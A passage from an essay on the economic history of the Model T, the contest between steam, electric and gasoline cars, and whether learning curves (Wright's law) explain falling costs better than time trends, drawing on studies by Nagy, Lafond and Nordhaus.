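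Ford turned to the chassis in August 1913, when assembling one took 12.5 hours of labour. A first attempt, in which a rope and hand crank pulled the frames along, cut this to just under six hours. A longer line cut it to three hours by October, and by April 1914 it was down to 93 minutes, a fall of 88% in eight months. Ford made about 260,000 cars in 1914. Eight months at that rate comes to about 174,000, fewer than the Model Ts it had already built, so its cumulative output had not doubled. A learning rate of 14% per doubling would therefore have predicted a saving of less than 14%. Chassis assembly was only part of the work, and the cost of the whole car fell far more gradually. But on this job most of the saving came from a new method, and experience mattered mainly for later adjustments.

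Other savings came from scale. Potter describes machines that did a single job on a single model, such as painting wheels or drilling the holes in an engine block. Ford also bought presses to stamp crankcases out of sheet steel, while other makers used heavier castings. It set up assembly plants around the country because a freight car could carry the parts for 26 Model Ts but only three or four finished cars. Such investments paid off only at a very large volume. By 1914 Ford produced about 20 cars per employee, compared with about four in the rest of the American industry.

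Ford's rivals could in principle buy the same kinds of machines, and Chevrolet eventually caught up. Eli and colleagues cite research by Raff showing that Chevrolet's unit costs roughly matched Ford's by 1926 or 1927. Half the cars on American roads were then Fords, so Chevrolet had done this with a fraction of Ford's production experience. This is evidence against a producer's own experience as the main cause of lower costs, although Chevrolet could copy Ford's example and still took more than a decade to catch up.

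Much of the remaining work was deliberate engineering. Ford's staff spent 11 months working out how to make the stamped crankcase. They replaced brass lamps with iron and steel ones, removed a water pump that turned out to be unnecessary, and designed a clamp that cut the time for one lathe operation by 90%. Some projects failed. In 1916 Ford gave up on a $180,000 piston-making machine and went back to simple lathes.

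Sales gave Ford a reason to do this work. Potter gives a calculation for a forged bracket that Ford eliminated. If fitting it took only one minute, leaving it off 200,000 cars a year saved more than 3,300 hours of labor, as well as the screws and the drilling. Production made this saving worth looking for, but it did not teach Ford anything in this case.

The order of events also supports a role for demand. By March 1909 Ford had stopped taking orders, because it had already sold everything the factory could make until August. The new factory and the assembly lines came later. Invention & Technology's *Henry Ford’s Big Flaw* likewise describes Ford's engineers as solving a problem that the car's popularity had created. Mowery and Rosenberg asked for evidence that demand had risen before an invention, and here it had. But customers were ordering a car that already offered more for its price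 than any other, so they were not supporting a poor product until it became a good one.

### Why the Model T spread in America and not abroad

Americans adopted the car far faster than anyone else. Eli and colleagues count fewer than 50 cars per 10,000 Americans in 1910 and more than 1,800 in 1930. In 1929 Germany had 30% as many telephones per person as the United States but only 4% as many motor vehicles, so a general American taste for new inventions cannot fully explain the gap. Income cannot fully explain it either, since Switzerland was richer than Alabama but had less than a sixth as many cars per person.

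Eli and colleagues argue that the Model T reached people who would not have bought any other car. Before it arrived, car ownership had grown at similar rates in rural and urban states. Between 1908 and 1915, cars per person grew by 840% in the least rural quarter of states and by 2,050% in the most rural quarter. County records for 1922 show that people in more rural counties owned more Model Ts, but not more cars of other makes. The Model T sat high enough for bad roads, and a farmer used to gasoline engines could repair it. Eli and colleagues accept that rural people might have started buying cars at about that time anyway, but they think this unlikely.

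High prices, not any particular dislike of the car, held back sales of the Model T abroad. In Canada, 45% of all cars were Model Ts in 1926, close to the American share, but Canadians owned only about half as many cars of any kind per person. Eli and colleagues searched newspaper advertisements from 18 countries for 1914 and 19 for 1922, and found that a Model T cost 20% to 50% more in Canada than in the United States and 20% to 150% more elsewhere. Tariffs were one reason for the higher prices. Canada's tariff was 35% until 1926.

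Ford also had a factory in Canada, just across the river from Detroit, so managers and engineers could easily travel between the two. Henry Ford thought the Canadian plant was large enough not to suffer from its size, yet its cars sold for more than Ford's American ones. If Ford's advantage had been only knowledge, we would expect the Canadian plant to have shared it. But a tariff on American cars also lets a local factory charge more whatever its costs are, so the difference in prices doesn't show that costs differed by as much.

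Eli and colleagues discuss another group of economists, who attribute most of the American lead to trade barriers combined with more expensive gasoline and lower incomes abroad. The explanations overlap because trade barriers helped make the Model T expensive abroad. In both explanations, the car became cheap before it spread. Wider ownership could then lead to further improvement, since more owners meant more votes for paved roads and more business for repair shops. Eli and colleagues consider the two directions of cause and effect very hard to separate, and they do not try to.

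The countries that started late eventually bought cars too. Americans had 595% more vehicles per person than the French in 1929, but only 22% more in 2020. Eli and colleagues suspect that the early start still affects how American cities are laid out and how little Americans use public transport, but they do not measure this.

### What the pursuit of low cost did to Ford

In 1921 Ford sold about 60% of the cars and trucks in the United States, and Chevrolet about 4%. Alfred Sloan, who later ran Chevrolet's parent company General Motors, wrote that competing head-on with Ford at the low end of the market would have been "suicidal". Ford went on selling the same basic car. By the middle of the decade buyers wanted a less spartan car, and Chevrolet offered one at a price many could afford.

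In 1927 Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A. The change shut down its production for nine months, and General Motors took over as market leader. The National Academies' *The Evolution of Technology* reports that Ford scrapped many machines, bought 4,500 new ones and rebuilt more than half of its machine tools. The assembly plants needed little alteration, but the engine and component plants were hard to convert because they were full of the single-purpose equipment that had made the Model T so cheap.

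In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1974, the business scholars William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used this case to warn that a firm that concentrates on moving down its cost curve becomes less able to introduce new products or respond to those of its competitors, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Limits of the learning curve*. They found similar examples in airframes and computers. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the people most skilled in the old technology have the most to lose by changing, which is one reason to expect this. Ford's loss was more tangible, because it had put its savings into machines that could make only one car.

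Low cost may not have made the trouble unavoidable. Ford kept the Model T for nineteen years at least partly because Henry Ford wanted to. For some time after the First World War, his company refused to put the steering wheel on the right for British customers. General Motors also built cars in large numbers, but it changed its models regularly. The episode also harmed Ford more than it slowed the car's improvement. Drivers who wanted a more comfortable car in 1927 could buy a Chevrolet, so the technology kept improving even though Ford, its most experienced maker, was not improving its own car.

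### Where particular improvements came from

The layout of the modern car owes a good deal to one customer, Emil Jellinek, a wealthy motoring enthusiast who sat on the board of the German firm Daimler. He asked Daimler's engineer Wilhelm Maybach for a new kind of car. Maybach's Mercedes of 1901 combined a four-cylinder front engine with a pressed-steel chassis, a better gearbox and a new type of radiator. Wells notes that historians often call it the first modern car. The French firm Panhard et Levassor had introduced the front engine in 1891, and American makers copied the arrangement after they saw it at the New York show of 1902. This is a good example of a user improving a technology, but it took a single rich, demanding customer with unusual influence over the manufacturer.

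The Model T's low weight depended on vanadium steel, a tough, light alloy developed by metallurgists. Henry Ford claimed to have discovered it almost by accident in the wreck of a French racing car. Wells points to more ordinary sources, noting that scientific journals read by Ford's managers had described the alloy and that an engineering convention had exhibited it in 1905. No American company sold it, so Ford paid for trial batches at a small furnace in Ohio. The firm's chief metallurgist, John Wandersee, later found that the right heat treatment gave ordinary alloys much the same qualities. Car buyers had no part in creating vanadium steel, but the prospect of selling to them gave Ford a reason to test it.

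Many smaller changes had to wait for better components. Raff and Trajtenberg trace the use of the half-floating rear axle, which was lighter and cheaper than the alternatives but put more stress on its bearings. It lost ground at first because bearings were not strong enough, but it came back as they improved, and by 1940 it had replaced nearly every other type. Single-plate clutches similarly did not suit heavy cars until better facing materials appeared. It is hard to tell whether these component improvements happened independently of the car, since bearing makers may well have improved their bearings to win carmakers' orders.

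Fuel was easier to get than Godin's account of the first cars implies. People already used gasoline for cleaning, and a writer in 1900 told motorists that any country drugstore sold it. According to research that Eli and colleagues cite, refuelling was adequate well before mass production made car sales boom. Gasoline cars thus had an early advantage, because sales to people who didn't drive had already put the fuel in shops.

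The electric starter and the closed steel body raise a different difficulty for the idea that production experience drives improvement. Ford had built far more cars than anyone else, yet it was late with the starter and went on selling basic transport while its customers' tastes changed. Many cars had electric starters by 1913, but the Model T did not offer one until 1919, and it remained optional until 1926. Closed steel bodies reached Ford's assembly plants only in 1925. According to the National Academies, they shifted what people wanted from basic transport to room, comfort and a smooth ride. Better-off motorists may have helped drive improvement in starters, because they were paying for them on more expensive cars six years before a Model T buyer could order one.

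## Steam, electric and gasoline cars compared

Steam and electric cars found early buyers in America and then lost out to gasoline cars. The history of the Model T cannot show what happened to them, because it and most of the cars that buyers compared it with ran on gasoline. In 1900, American factories built more steam cars and more electric cars than gasoline cars. If early adoption were enough to drive a technology's progress, steam should have had the best chance of becoming the standard car.

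The economist James Foreman-Peck (2019), in *An American and European Technological Difference*, gives American output from the census:

| Year | Steam | Electric | Gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1,681 (40%) | 1,575 (38%) | 936 (22%) |
| 1904 | 1,568 (7%) | 1,425 (7%) | 18,699 (86%) |
| 1909 | 2,374 (2%) | 3,826 (3%) | 120,393 (95%) |

Makers of steam and electric cars built more cars in 1909 than in 1900, and electric output more than doubled. But nearly all the new customers bought gasoline cars.

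### How chance could pick a winner

Lock-in is one possible explanation, and it does not require the gasoline car to have been better. In the model that Arthur (1983) sets out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time and in random order. Each chooses between two technologies and keeps that choice. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half the other. Each sale makes the technology a little more attractive to later buyers, for example because makers learn from it. A buyer abandons a natural preference when the other technology's lead in sales exceeds

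(extra value the buyer puts on the favourite) / (value that each sale adds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that country drivers value a gasoline car at 10 and a steam car at 7.5, that town drivers value them the other way round, and that each sale adds 1. The required lead is more than 2.5, or three cars. One run might go like this:

| Buyer | Type | Value of gasoline car | Value of steam car | Buys | Total sold (gasoline, steam) |
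|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Town | 7.5 | 10 | Steam | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Country | 10 | 8.5 | Gasoline | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Country | 11 | 8.5 | Gasoline | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Town | 9.5 | 11 | Steam | 2, 2 |
| 5 | Country | 12 | 9.5 | Gasoline | 3, 2 |
| 6 | Country | 13 | 9.5 | Gasoline | 4, 2 |
| 7 | Country | 14 | 9.5 | Gasoline | 5, 2 |
| 8 | Town | 12.5 | 12 | Gasoline | 6, 2 |

The eighth buyer prefers steam but buys gasoline, because five earlier sales have improved it. Every later buyer buys gasoline too, so its lead keeps growing. If buyers 5, 6 and 7 had been town drivers, steam would have won just as completely. With these numbers, steam and gasoline each win half the runs, and a run takes nine buyers on average to settle. Stronger preferences change the odds, but the outcome still depends on chance. If country drivers valued a steam car at only 4.5, steam would need a lead of six to win them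 over, and gasoline would win two runs in three.

The winner can also be the technology with less potential. Suppose all buyers are alike, a gasoline car is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each sale, and a steam car is worth 9 at first and gains 2. Everyone buys gasoline, since nobody has a reason to buy the first steam car. After 100 sales the next buyer gets a car worth 110, but would have got a steam car worth 209 if the first hundred had bought steam. This is the clearest form of the destination claim. In this model, a small subsidy to the first steam buyer would have changed the outcome, but the same subsidy after the hundredth gasoline sale would have no effect.

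Arthur notes that the result weakens if the gains from adoption run out, as they do in Young's model of bounded learning, because both technologies can then survive. The size of the gain from each sale also matters. If each sale in the first example added 0.01 instead of 1, one side would need a lead of about 250 cars, and the average run would take about 63,000 buyers. Americans had registered only about 55,000 cars by the end of 1904, according to FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*, and gasoline cars already made up 86% of output. Pure chance could have settled the contest that quickly only if early sales made a large difference to later buyers.

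Arthur suggests that gasoline gained its lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline models were temporarily better than the steam models. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to gasoline, and volume production made the lead permanent. The census figures are hard to reconcile with this account, because steam output was still nearly twice gasoline output in 1900.

### Steam cars and the price of fuel

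In an earlier paper, *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, Foreman-Peck argues that each country's choice of engine followed from what it had in abundance. Steam cars burned gasoline or kerosene to boil water. This took roughly twice as much fuel as burning it inside the engine, and early steamers also used about a gallon of water per mile. But the steam engine was simple, needed no gearbox and could not stall, so firms could build it with less skilled labour. The average American steamer cost $682 in 1900, against $938 for a gasoline car and $1,822 for an electric.

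America had cheap oil, plenty of water and scarce skilled labour, while European motorists paid two to three times as much for fuel. Foreman-Peck calculates the extra fuel cost of a steam car for a buyer who drove 6,000 miles a year for five years. He assumes 16 miles per gallon for steam and 24 for gasoline, the averages from a British trial of 1902. At the European price of 35 cents a gallon, the steamer's fuel cost about $44 more a year, or roughly £39 over five years after discounting at 5%. The American Locomobile steamer sold for £200 in Britain and a small Renault gasoline car for £245, so the extra fuel cost offset most of the saving on the purchase price. At American fuel prices the extra cost was only about £13.

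The number of firms building each type and the prices of cars in Britain both fit this account. Between 1895 and 1904, 133 of 630 American car makers chose steam, compared with 20 of 334 in Britain and 9 of 322 in France. Foreman-Peck compared 42 cars that finished the 1902 trial and found that buyers paid less for cars that used a lot of fuel. He found that American steamers were otherwise priced like other cars with the same power and number of cylinders, so a steam car was still a reasonable purchase in 1902.

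Cheap fuel helps explain why Americans bought steam cars, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stopped. Gasoline still cost only 17 cents a gallon in America in 1913, when motorists in London and Paris paid 50, yet steam's share had collapsed by 1904. Foreman-Peck argues that running costs mattered more as cars became more reliable and people drove them further, and that the gasoline engine was improving faster. Steam cars' heavy fuel use could be reduced. In an American trial he reports, White steamers, which had a condenser to recover their water, used between 5.75 and 9 gallons of fuel per 100 miles, while gasoline cars averaged 6.2. The condenser added to the price, however, and a low price had been steam's main attraction.

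Foreman-Peck also offers evidence against lock-in. The steam-powered Locomobile was the first American car to sell in large numbers, reaching 5,200 between 1899 and 1903. If the leader in volume always pulled further ahead, Locomobile should have kept its lead. Instead, the gasoline Oldsmobile sold 2,500 in 1902, 4,000 in 1903 and 5,000 in 1904, the year Locomobile gave up steam. Other firms made more than 70% of the gasoline cars of 1904, so no single producer's scale can explain the result. Steam and gasoline cars also shared many parts, so cheaper parts helped both.

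This rules out the simplest version of lock-in, in which the first firm to reach high-volume production wins. It is weaker evidence against Arthur's model, in which the lead can change until one technology gets far enough ahead. Steam's lead in 1900 may have been too small to lock it in. But nobody has measured how large a lead was needed, so the model is consistent with almost any early history.

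He also argues from probability that if steam had a 50% chance of winning in each of four countries, its chance of losing in all four was 0.5^4, or about 6%. This assumes the four contests were independent, but they weren't. American firms hired French engineers and copied French designs, and France exported cars to Britain. If the four countries amounted to one or two separate contests, steam had a 50% or 25% chance of losing in all of them, so that result would not be surprising.

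The stronger evidence is the early progress of the gasoline engine, which came before there was a mass market. Engines before Gottlieb Daimler's weighed about 300 pounds per horsepower. Daimler's weighed 90, and the French firm De Dion-Bouton had reached 25 by 1895. The firm's founder had won the Paris–Rouen trial of 1894 in a steamer, but his steamers failed to finish the next year's race and he turned to gasoline. Average speeds in French road races rose from 11.8 miles per hour over 744 miles in 1895 to 26.5 over 1,440 miles in 1899. Only 9 cars finished in 1895 and 11 in 1899. The racing improvements came from use, but by only a few drivers, and engineers developed the lighter engine. French demand may still have paid for that engineering, since De Dion-Bouton sold engines to other firms, and by 1898 half of the ninety exhibitors at a Paris show were using them.

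Some events that writers blame for steam's defeat came too late to matter. The Roots of Progress recounts that in 1914 officials in New England closed public horse troughs to stop an epidemic of hoof-and-mouth disease, and steam cars lost a convenient source of water. By then steam cars had been a marginal product for a decade.

### Electric cars and the power grid

Of the three types of car, electric cars had the largest organised early adopter, the Electric Vehicle Company. It planned to run 12,000 electric taxis in American cities and put about 2,000 into service, more than the whole country's output of electric cars in 1900. The batteries weighed a ton, and the company had to replace them after each trip. It defaulted in 1907. In *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), an article in the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine, the historian David Kirsch says the failure hurt the electric car industry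 for years. He thinks people blamed the technology, perhaps unfairly, for a bad business plan. A large early deployment can therefore set a technology back if it fails expensively and publicly.

The promise of better batteries also hurt sales of electric cars. Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to a much better battery, but it did not properly reach the market until 1909. Kirsch argues that many people who might have bought an electric car waited or bought a gasoline one instead. Buyers in Arthur's model cannot wait, so it leaves out this effect.

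Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, make the most detailed case that the electric car could have won. They collected data on more than 36,000 passenger car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942. They matched each model's specifications to local conditions, including roads, gasoline supply and electricity generation, and estimated how those conditions affected makers' choice of engine.

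Electric cars cost more on average, mainly because makers aimed them at wealthy buyers. After adjusting for performance and other features, the researchers found that prices were about equal, according to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a news account of the study. The two types had similar ranges, which grew at about the same rate between the mid-1890s and the mid-1910s. This is some evidence against the claim that early adoption is the main cause of progress, since gasoline cars were by then outselling electric cars by more than thirty to one. But batteries also had other uses, so electric car sales were not the only source of experience with them.

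Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved roads also helped, because a heavy battery made a car hard to drive on mud. Taalbi and Nielsen used their estimates to simulate an America that had the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922 in 1902. In that simulation, most makers would have chosen electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker's (2021) summary, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that the electric share might have reached 68–79% with the grid 20 years ahead. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided system the most plausible result, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside.

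The size of this effect is uncertain. The data count models rather than sales, a weakness they share with Raff and Trajtenberg's price data. Places with early electricity were also likely to be rich and urban, with short trips, and a statistical model can only partly separate these influences. Even at equal range, electric cars were less convenient because recharging took many hours. Range estimates also differ. Taalbi and Nielsen put the average at about 90 miles per charge in the 1910s, while Rhodes gives 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. Batteries needed replacing at least every other year. British figures for 1900 that Foreman-Peck reproduces put the running cost of an electric two-seater at nearly twice that of a small gasoline car, even excluding the electric car's depreciation. However, British electricity was unusually expensive, and Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that electric cars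 would have lowered American running costs.

Comparing countries gives a rough check on how much electricity supply mattered. Germany had a well-developed supply and strong electrical firms, and 13% of its car makers between 1895 and 1904 chose electric power. The share was 11% in the United States and about 6% in both Britain and France, where electric power cost more or was less developed. Taalbi and Nielsen would expect this pattern, but 85% of German makers still chose gasoline. This does not refute the simulation, because Germany's supply in 1900 was well short of America's in 1922, though it suggests that a moderately better grid would not have been enough.

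Shops already sold gasoline for other purposes, while electric car owners depended on charging stations. According to IEEE (2025), the builders of these stations were divided between serving touring drivers and serving city commuters. The trade association did not publish a standard charging plug until February 1914.

Some writers have blamed the electric car's decline on its image as a woman's car. Taalbi (2025), in *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, found that early advertisements targeted businessmen and family men, and that makers turned to women as their market share fell. The image therefore did not start the decline, though it may have made recovery harder.

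### Did the first countries stay ahead?

Engineers in Germany built the first practical gasoline cars in the 1880s, but Germans were slow to buy them. Officials thought the railways were good enough and restricted road vehicles, and Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900. France, which had good roads and a large export market in Britain, took the lead. It made about 5,800 cars in 1900, while the United States made 4,192. De Dion-Bouton alone made 1,200 small gasoline cars, more gasoline cars than all American firms combined.

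By 1904, four years before the Model T, the United States was ahead of France, with 21,692 cars to 16,900. In 1913 American firms made about 400,000 vehicles and French firms 45,000, according to Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*. Britain, where safety laws had held back motor vehicles until 1896, made very few in 1900 but 34,000 in 1913, about three-quarters of the French total. It had narrowed the gap even though French output had grown nearly eightfold since 1900.

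The French lead in design did not last much longer. In the British trial of 1902, all the American cars were cheap steamers. A year later, gasoline cars from Winton, Cadillac and Oldsmobile finished the course. Winton had hired its chief engineer from Panhard et Levassor, and other American firms had also recruited in France. Americans could skip part of the expensive early development because the French had already done it.

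Being first did not give a country lasting dominance of the industry. French buyers may still have contributed, since American makers might have had less to copy without them. Early use in one country probably sped up the car's development everywhere, but the benefit to that country was brief. Meanwhile, a country with 45% tariffs, like the United States, could protect makers who were behind.

### Could the losing technologies come back?

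Lock-in may better explain why gasoline cars stayed dominant than why they became dominant. The economist Richard Nelson, whom Rhodes quotes, describes how drivers who learned on gasoline cars bought gasoline cars, and how more cars made it profitable to build filling stations and search for oil. Taalbi and Nielsen likewise think the choice was fixed by the 1910s, because makers did not switch back to electric cars as the electricity grid spread. The economist Stephen Margolis disagrees and expects entrepreneurs to organise a change once its benefits clearly exceed its costs. Both views are consistent with makers not switching, because gasoline cars had improved a great deal by the time most Americans had electricity.

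Steam and electric vehicles survived in commercial use where costs suited them. British firms went on using steam lorries fired with solid fuel long after steam cars had disappeared. Foreman-Peck notes that when the national grid lowered British electricity prices in the 1930s, British firms took up electric delivery vans more eagerly than firms elsewhere. This made the electric milk float a familiar sight. After thirty years of gasoline dominance, electric vehicles could still compete on short, regular routes. Nothing similar happened with private cars for most of the century, and electric cars eventually returned with far better batteries.

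Early adopters tried each kind of car, and a few thousand vehicles were enough to reveal the steam car's heavy water use and the electric car's dependence on charging. After that, fuel costs, the faster progress of the gasoline engine and the lack of electricity outside cities explain more of the outcome than which kind had sold the most by 1900. The best evidence that history could have gone differently concerns the power grid. Another few thousand early buyers of electric cars would have done little for people without electricity at home, unless their purchases had also persuaded someone to build the grid sooner.

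## Cost curves across many technologies

The car is a single case in which vehicles, roads, fuels and incomes all changed together. Researchers have used cost records for dozens of other products, from beer to transistors, to test Wright's law against Moore's law, usually by comparing forecasts. If production lowers costs, knowing how much an industry will produce should allow better cost forecasts than knowing only the date.

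### Forecasting from past records

Nagy and colleagues ran this test on 62 products, including chemicals, energy technologies and electronic components. They used every product for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on output and on cost or price, and the longest record covered 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which is crude because a modern transistor does more than an early one.

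For each product, the researchers picked a past year, fitted a formula to the data up to that year, and compared its predictions for each later year with the actual costs. The six formulas they tested were Wright's law, Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and three others in which cost depends on current output alone, on current and total output, or on total output and calendar time. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 37,745 forecast errors.

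Wright's law forecast best, but its advantage over Moore's law at long range was small and on the edge of statistical significance. The fitted error curves imply that forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and about 3 twenty years ahead, whichever law the forecaster uses. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to predict.

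The rule based on current output alone, which attributes falling costs purely to economies of scale, made worse short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues infer that past production carries some information that current production lacks, as it would if producers learn. The gap was small, so they think scale matters too. Few of their products ever had a large fall in yearly output. Such falls would help separate scale from learning, because they reduce current output but not total past output.

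A formula combining total output and calendar time could have shown how much progress to attribute to each of the two laws. Nagy and colleagues had to drop it from the comparison because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, which usually means that a formula has fitted random variation in the data.

### Why the two laws coincide

Devendra Sahal explained the near tie in 1979, long before anyone had made the comparison. Suppose that a product gets 3% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production, and that total output doubles every seven years. The cost then falls by 19% every seven years, and so by 19% with each doubling of output. A plot of cost against total output will show a perfect Wright curve with a learning rate of 19%, even though production caused none of the decline.

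In general, if cost falls at a steady rate m and total output grows at a steady rate g, the data will follow Wright's law with the exponent

b = m / g

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) checked this on 51 technologies. The table gives some of its estimates. The rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 0.12 means cost dropped by about 11% a year.

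| Product | Yearly fall in cost (m) | Yearly growth of total output (g) | m / g | Fitted Wright exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is close for the first three. It is looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose output grew much less steadily.

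The same division gives implausibly high learning rates for products that grow slowly. The entry for cars uses a measure of performance in place of cost, and total distance driven in place of units built. Performance improved by 0.076 a year while total distance grew by only 0.027, so the fitted exponent is 2.8 and the apparent learning rate is 86% per doubling. The apparent rate for milk is 83%. This is partly because Lafond and colleagues had to estimate production before the records began, and their correction is largest for slow-growing products.

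One might hope that booms and slumps would break the tie, since output rarely grows smoothly from year to year. Adding up past production hides most of these swings. If output has long grown by 10% a year, the total made so far is about eleven times last year's output. Should output suddenly halve, the total still grows by 5% that year, compared with the usual 10%. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing:

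variance of growth in total output ≈ variance of growth in yearly output × tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(x) is close to x when x is small. With g at 0.10, growth in total output varies about a fifth as much as growth in yearly output. Beer fits the pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.091 for growth in yearly output and 0.016 for growth in total output.

### How much does knowing future production help?

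Lafond and colleagues also repeated the forecasting comparison with a different method. They related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in total output, because two quantities that both trend for decades will correlate even if they are unrelated. In about half their products, a regression on the levels instead of the changes showed signs of this problem. They used six years of data at a time and forecast up to twenty years ahead. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though its forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

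Their error formula shows why. For Moore's law, the expected squared error of a forecast h years ahead is

s² × (h + h²/m)

where s is the size of the yearly random shocks and m is now the number of past yearly changes in the data. The h stands for shocks that have yet to happen, and h²/m for the forecaster's error in estimating the trend. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30.

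Wright's law has the same formula, except that the second term, h²/m, is multiplied by r²/(r² + v), where r is the average growth in total output and v is its variance. This assumes that average growth stays the same in future. Irregular growth therefore shrinks this term. For solar modules the factor is about 0.85, which lowers the bracket from 30 to 27 and the typical error by about 5%. For beer it is about 0.99, so knowing future production hardly helps. The second term would halve only if the standard deviation of growth were as large as its average.

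An earlier study by Alberth found that Wright's law did far better than a time trend, so not every study finds a near tie. The choice of products also favours smooth curves, because the data come mostly from experience curves that other researchers had already published, and Lafond and colleagues kept only products with significant improvement and growing output. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it.

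Short records can also mislead. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* provides a longer one for American coal plants. The cost of building a kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, and then levelled off. Total capacity built kept growing throughout, so a curve fitted in 1970 would have predicted falling costs for the next twenty years, when they actually rose. Pollution controls account for at least part of the rise. They also made plants cleaner, so the cost per kilowatt overstates how much the plants got worse.

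### Nordhaus's criticism

If the two laws forecast equally well, a forecaster can use either, but a government deciding whether to subsidise purchases needs to know whether production causes the fall in cost, because purchases speed progress only if it does. The economist William Nordhaus thinks learning curves make the case for such subsidies look stronger than it is. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he notes that cheaper products sell more, which Sahal's argument leaves out.

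Let p be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the yearly growth of output. Cost falls at a rate a for reasons other than learning, and also falls with experience, with a true exponent of b:

p = a + b × g

Demand grows at a rate d anyway, and by a further e% for each 1% fall in price, where e is the price elasticity:

g = d + e × p

Prices follow costs, and total output grows as fast as yearly output. Solving the two equations gives

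p = (a + b × d) / (1 - b × e)

g = (a × e + d) / (1 - b × e)

A researcher who plots the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of total output will measure the slope -p/g, which is

-(a + b × d) / (a × e + d)

Suppose that nobody learns anything from production (b = 0), cost falls by 3% a year (a = 0.03), demand at a constant price grows by 5% a year (d = 0.05), and e is 1. Output then grows by 8% a year, because the falling price adds 3% to demand. The slope is -0.03/0.08, or -0.375, which gives an apparent learning rate of about 23%. That rate would not have surprised Wright, even though experience did not lower cost at all in this example.

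If b is instead 0.15, the true learning rate is about 10%. The slope becomes -0.0375/0.08, or about -0.47, and the apparent learning rate is about 28%. A planner who relied on the chart would expect almost three times the actual cost reduction from each doubling.

The size of the mistake follows from dividing the first equation by g:

apparent exponent = b + a/g

The apparent exponent is therefore too high whenever cost would have fallen anyway, and the error is larger when output grows slowly. If cost would have fallen 3% a year regardless, beer's learning rate drops from 15% to about 3%, since its total output grew by only about 15% a year. The rate for solar modules, whose output grew faster, drops from 23% to about 18%. The background trend for solar may have been larger than 3%, however, since Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system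 optimization*, note that much of the historical improvement in solar cells came from the semiconductor industry.

The same arithmetic applies to the Model T. Between 1909 and 1921 its inflation-adjusted price fell by about 12% a year in logarithmic terms, while Ford's total output grew by about 52% a year, which gives the learning rate of 14% found earlier. If the car would have become 3% cheaper each year without Ford's production, the learning rate is about 11%. If the background trend was 6%, roughly the annual fall in Raff and Trajtenberg's quality-adjusted price across all makes between 1910 and 1922, the rate is about 7%. But other firms also learned by building cars, so that trend, though external to Ford, may still have depended on car production.

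A similar problem affects the term a in Nordhaus's own equations. It covers every source of falling cost other than learning, including research, economies of scale and knowledge from other industries. Sales may pay for research and justify larger factories, so some of a could depend on deployment even though none of it is learning by doing. His criticism is strong against the idea that producers learn from experience at the rate the curve suggests, but weaker against the broader claim that a larger market lowers cost.

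### What happens when researchers try to separate them

Including both time and total output in the same regression does not reliably separate their effects, because the two variables move so closely together that the regression can offset a large effect of one with a large opposite effect of the other. When Nordhaus regressed American business productivity from 1948 to 2007 on total output alone, the learning exponent was 0.28. When he added time, it rose to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. Since productivity grew by about 1% a year, the second regression must assign time a large negative effect, as though business would have become less productive each year without learning.

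Nordhaus also estimated learning exponents for 34 industries. When output was the only explanatory variable, only four industries had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The correlation between these estimates and those with a time trend added was 0.009. Each industry makes many products that change over time, so this is a poor test of learning in any one product. Nordhaus defends using industry data because official statisticians measure industry output and prices with unusual care.

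Other researchers relate cost to more specific variables than time. Ouassou and colleagues describe a two-factor curve in which cost falls with both total output and cumulative research spending. A curve based on output alone attributes the cost reductions from research to production, so adding research or material prices usually lowers the learning rate. In one study of solar modules that they cite, the rate fell from 21% to 15.6%. For wind power, a two-factor study of the United States estimated learning by doing at 17.5% per doubling of output, while a multi-factor study of European countries estimated it at about 2.5%. Countries may really differ, but a sevenfold gap suggests that the results depend heavily on the model and the data.

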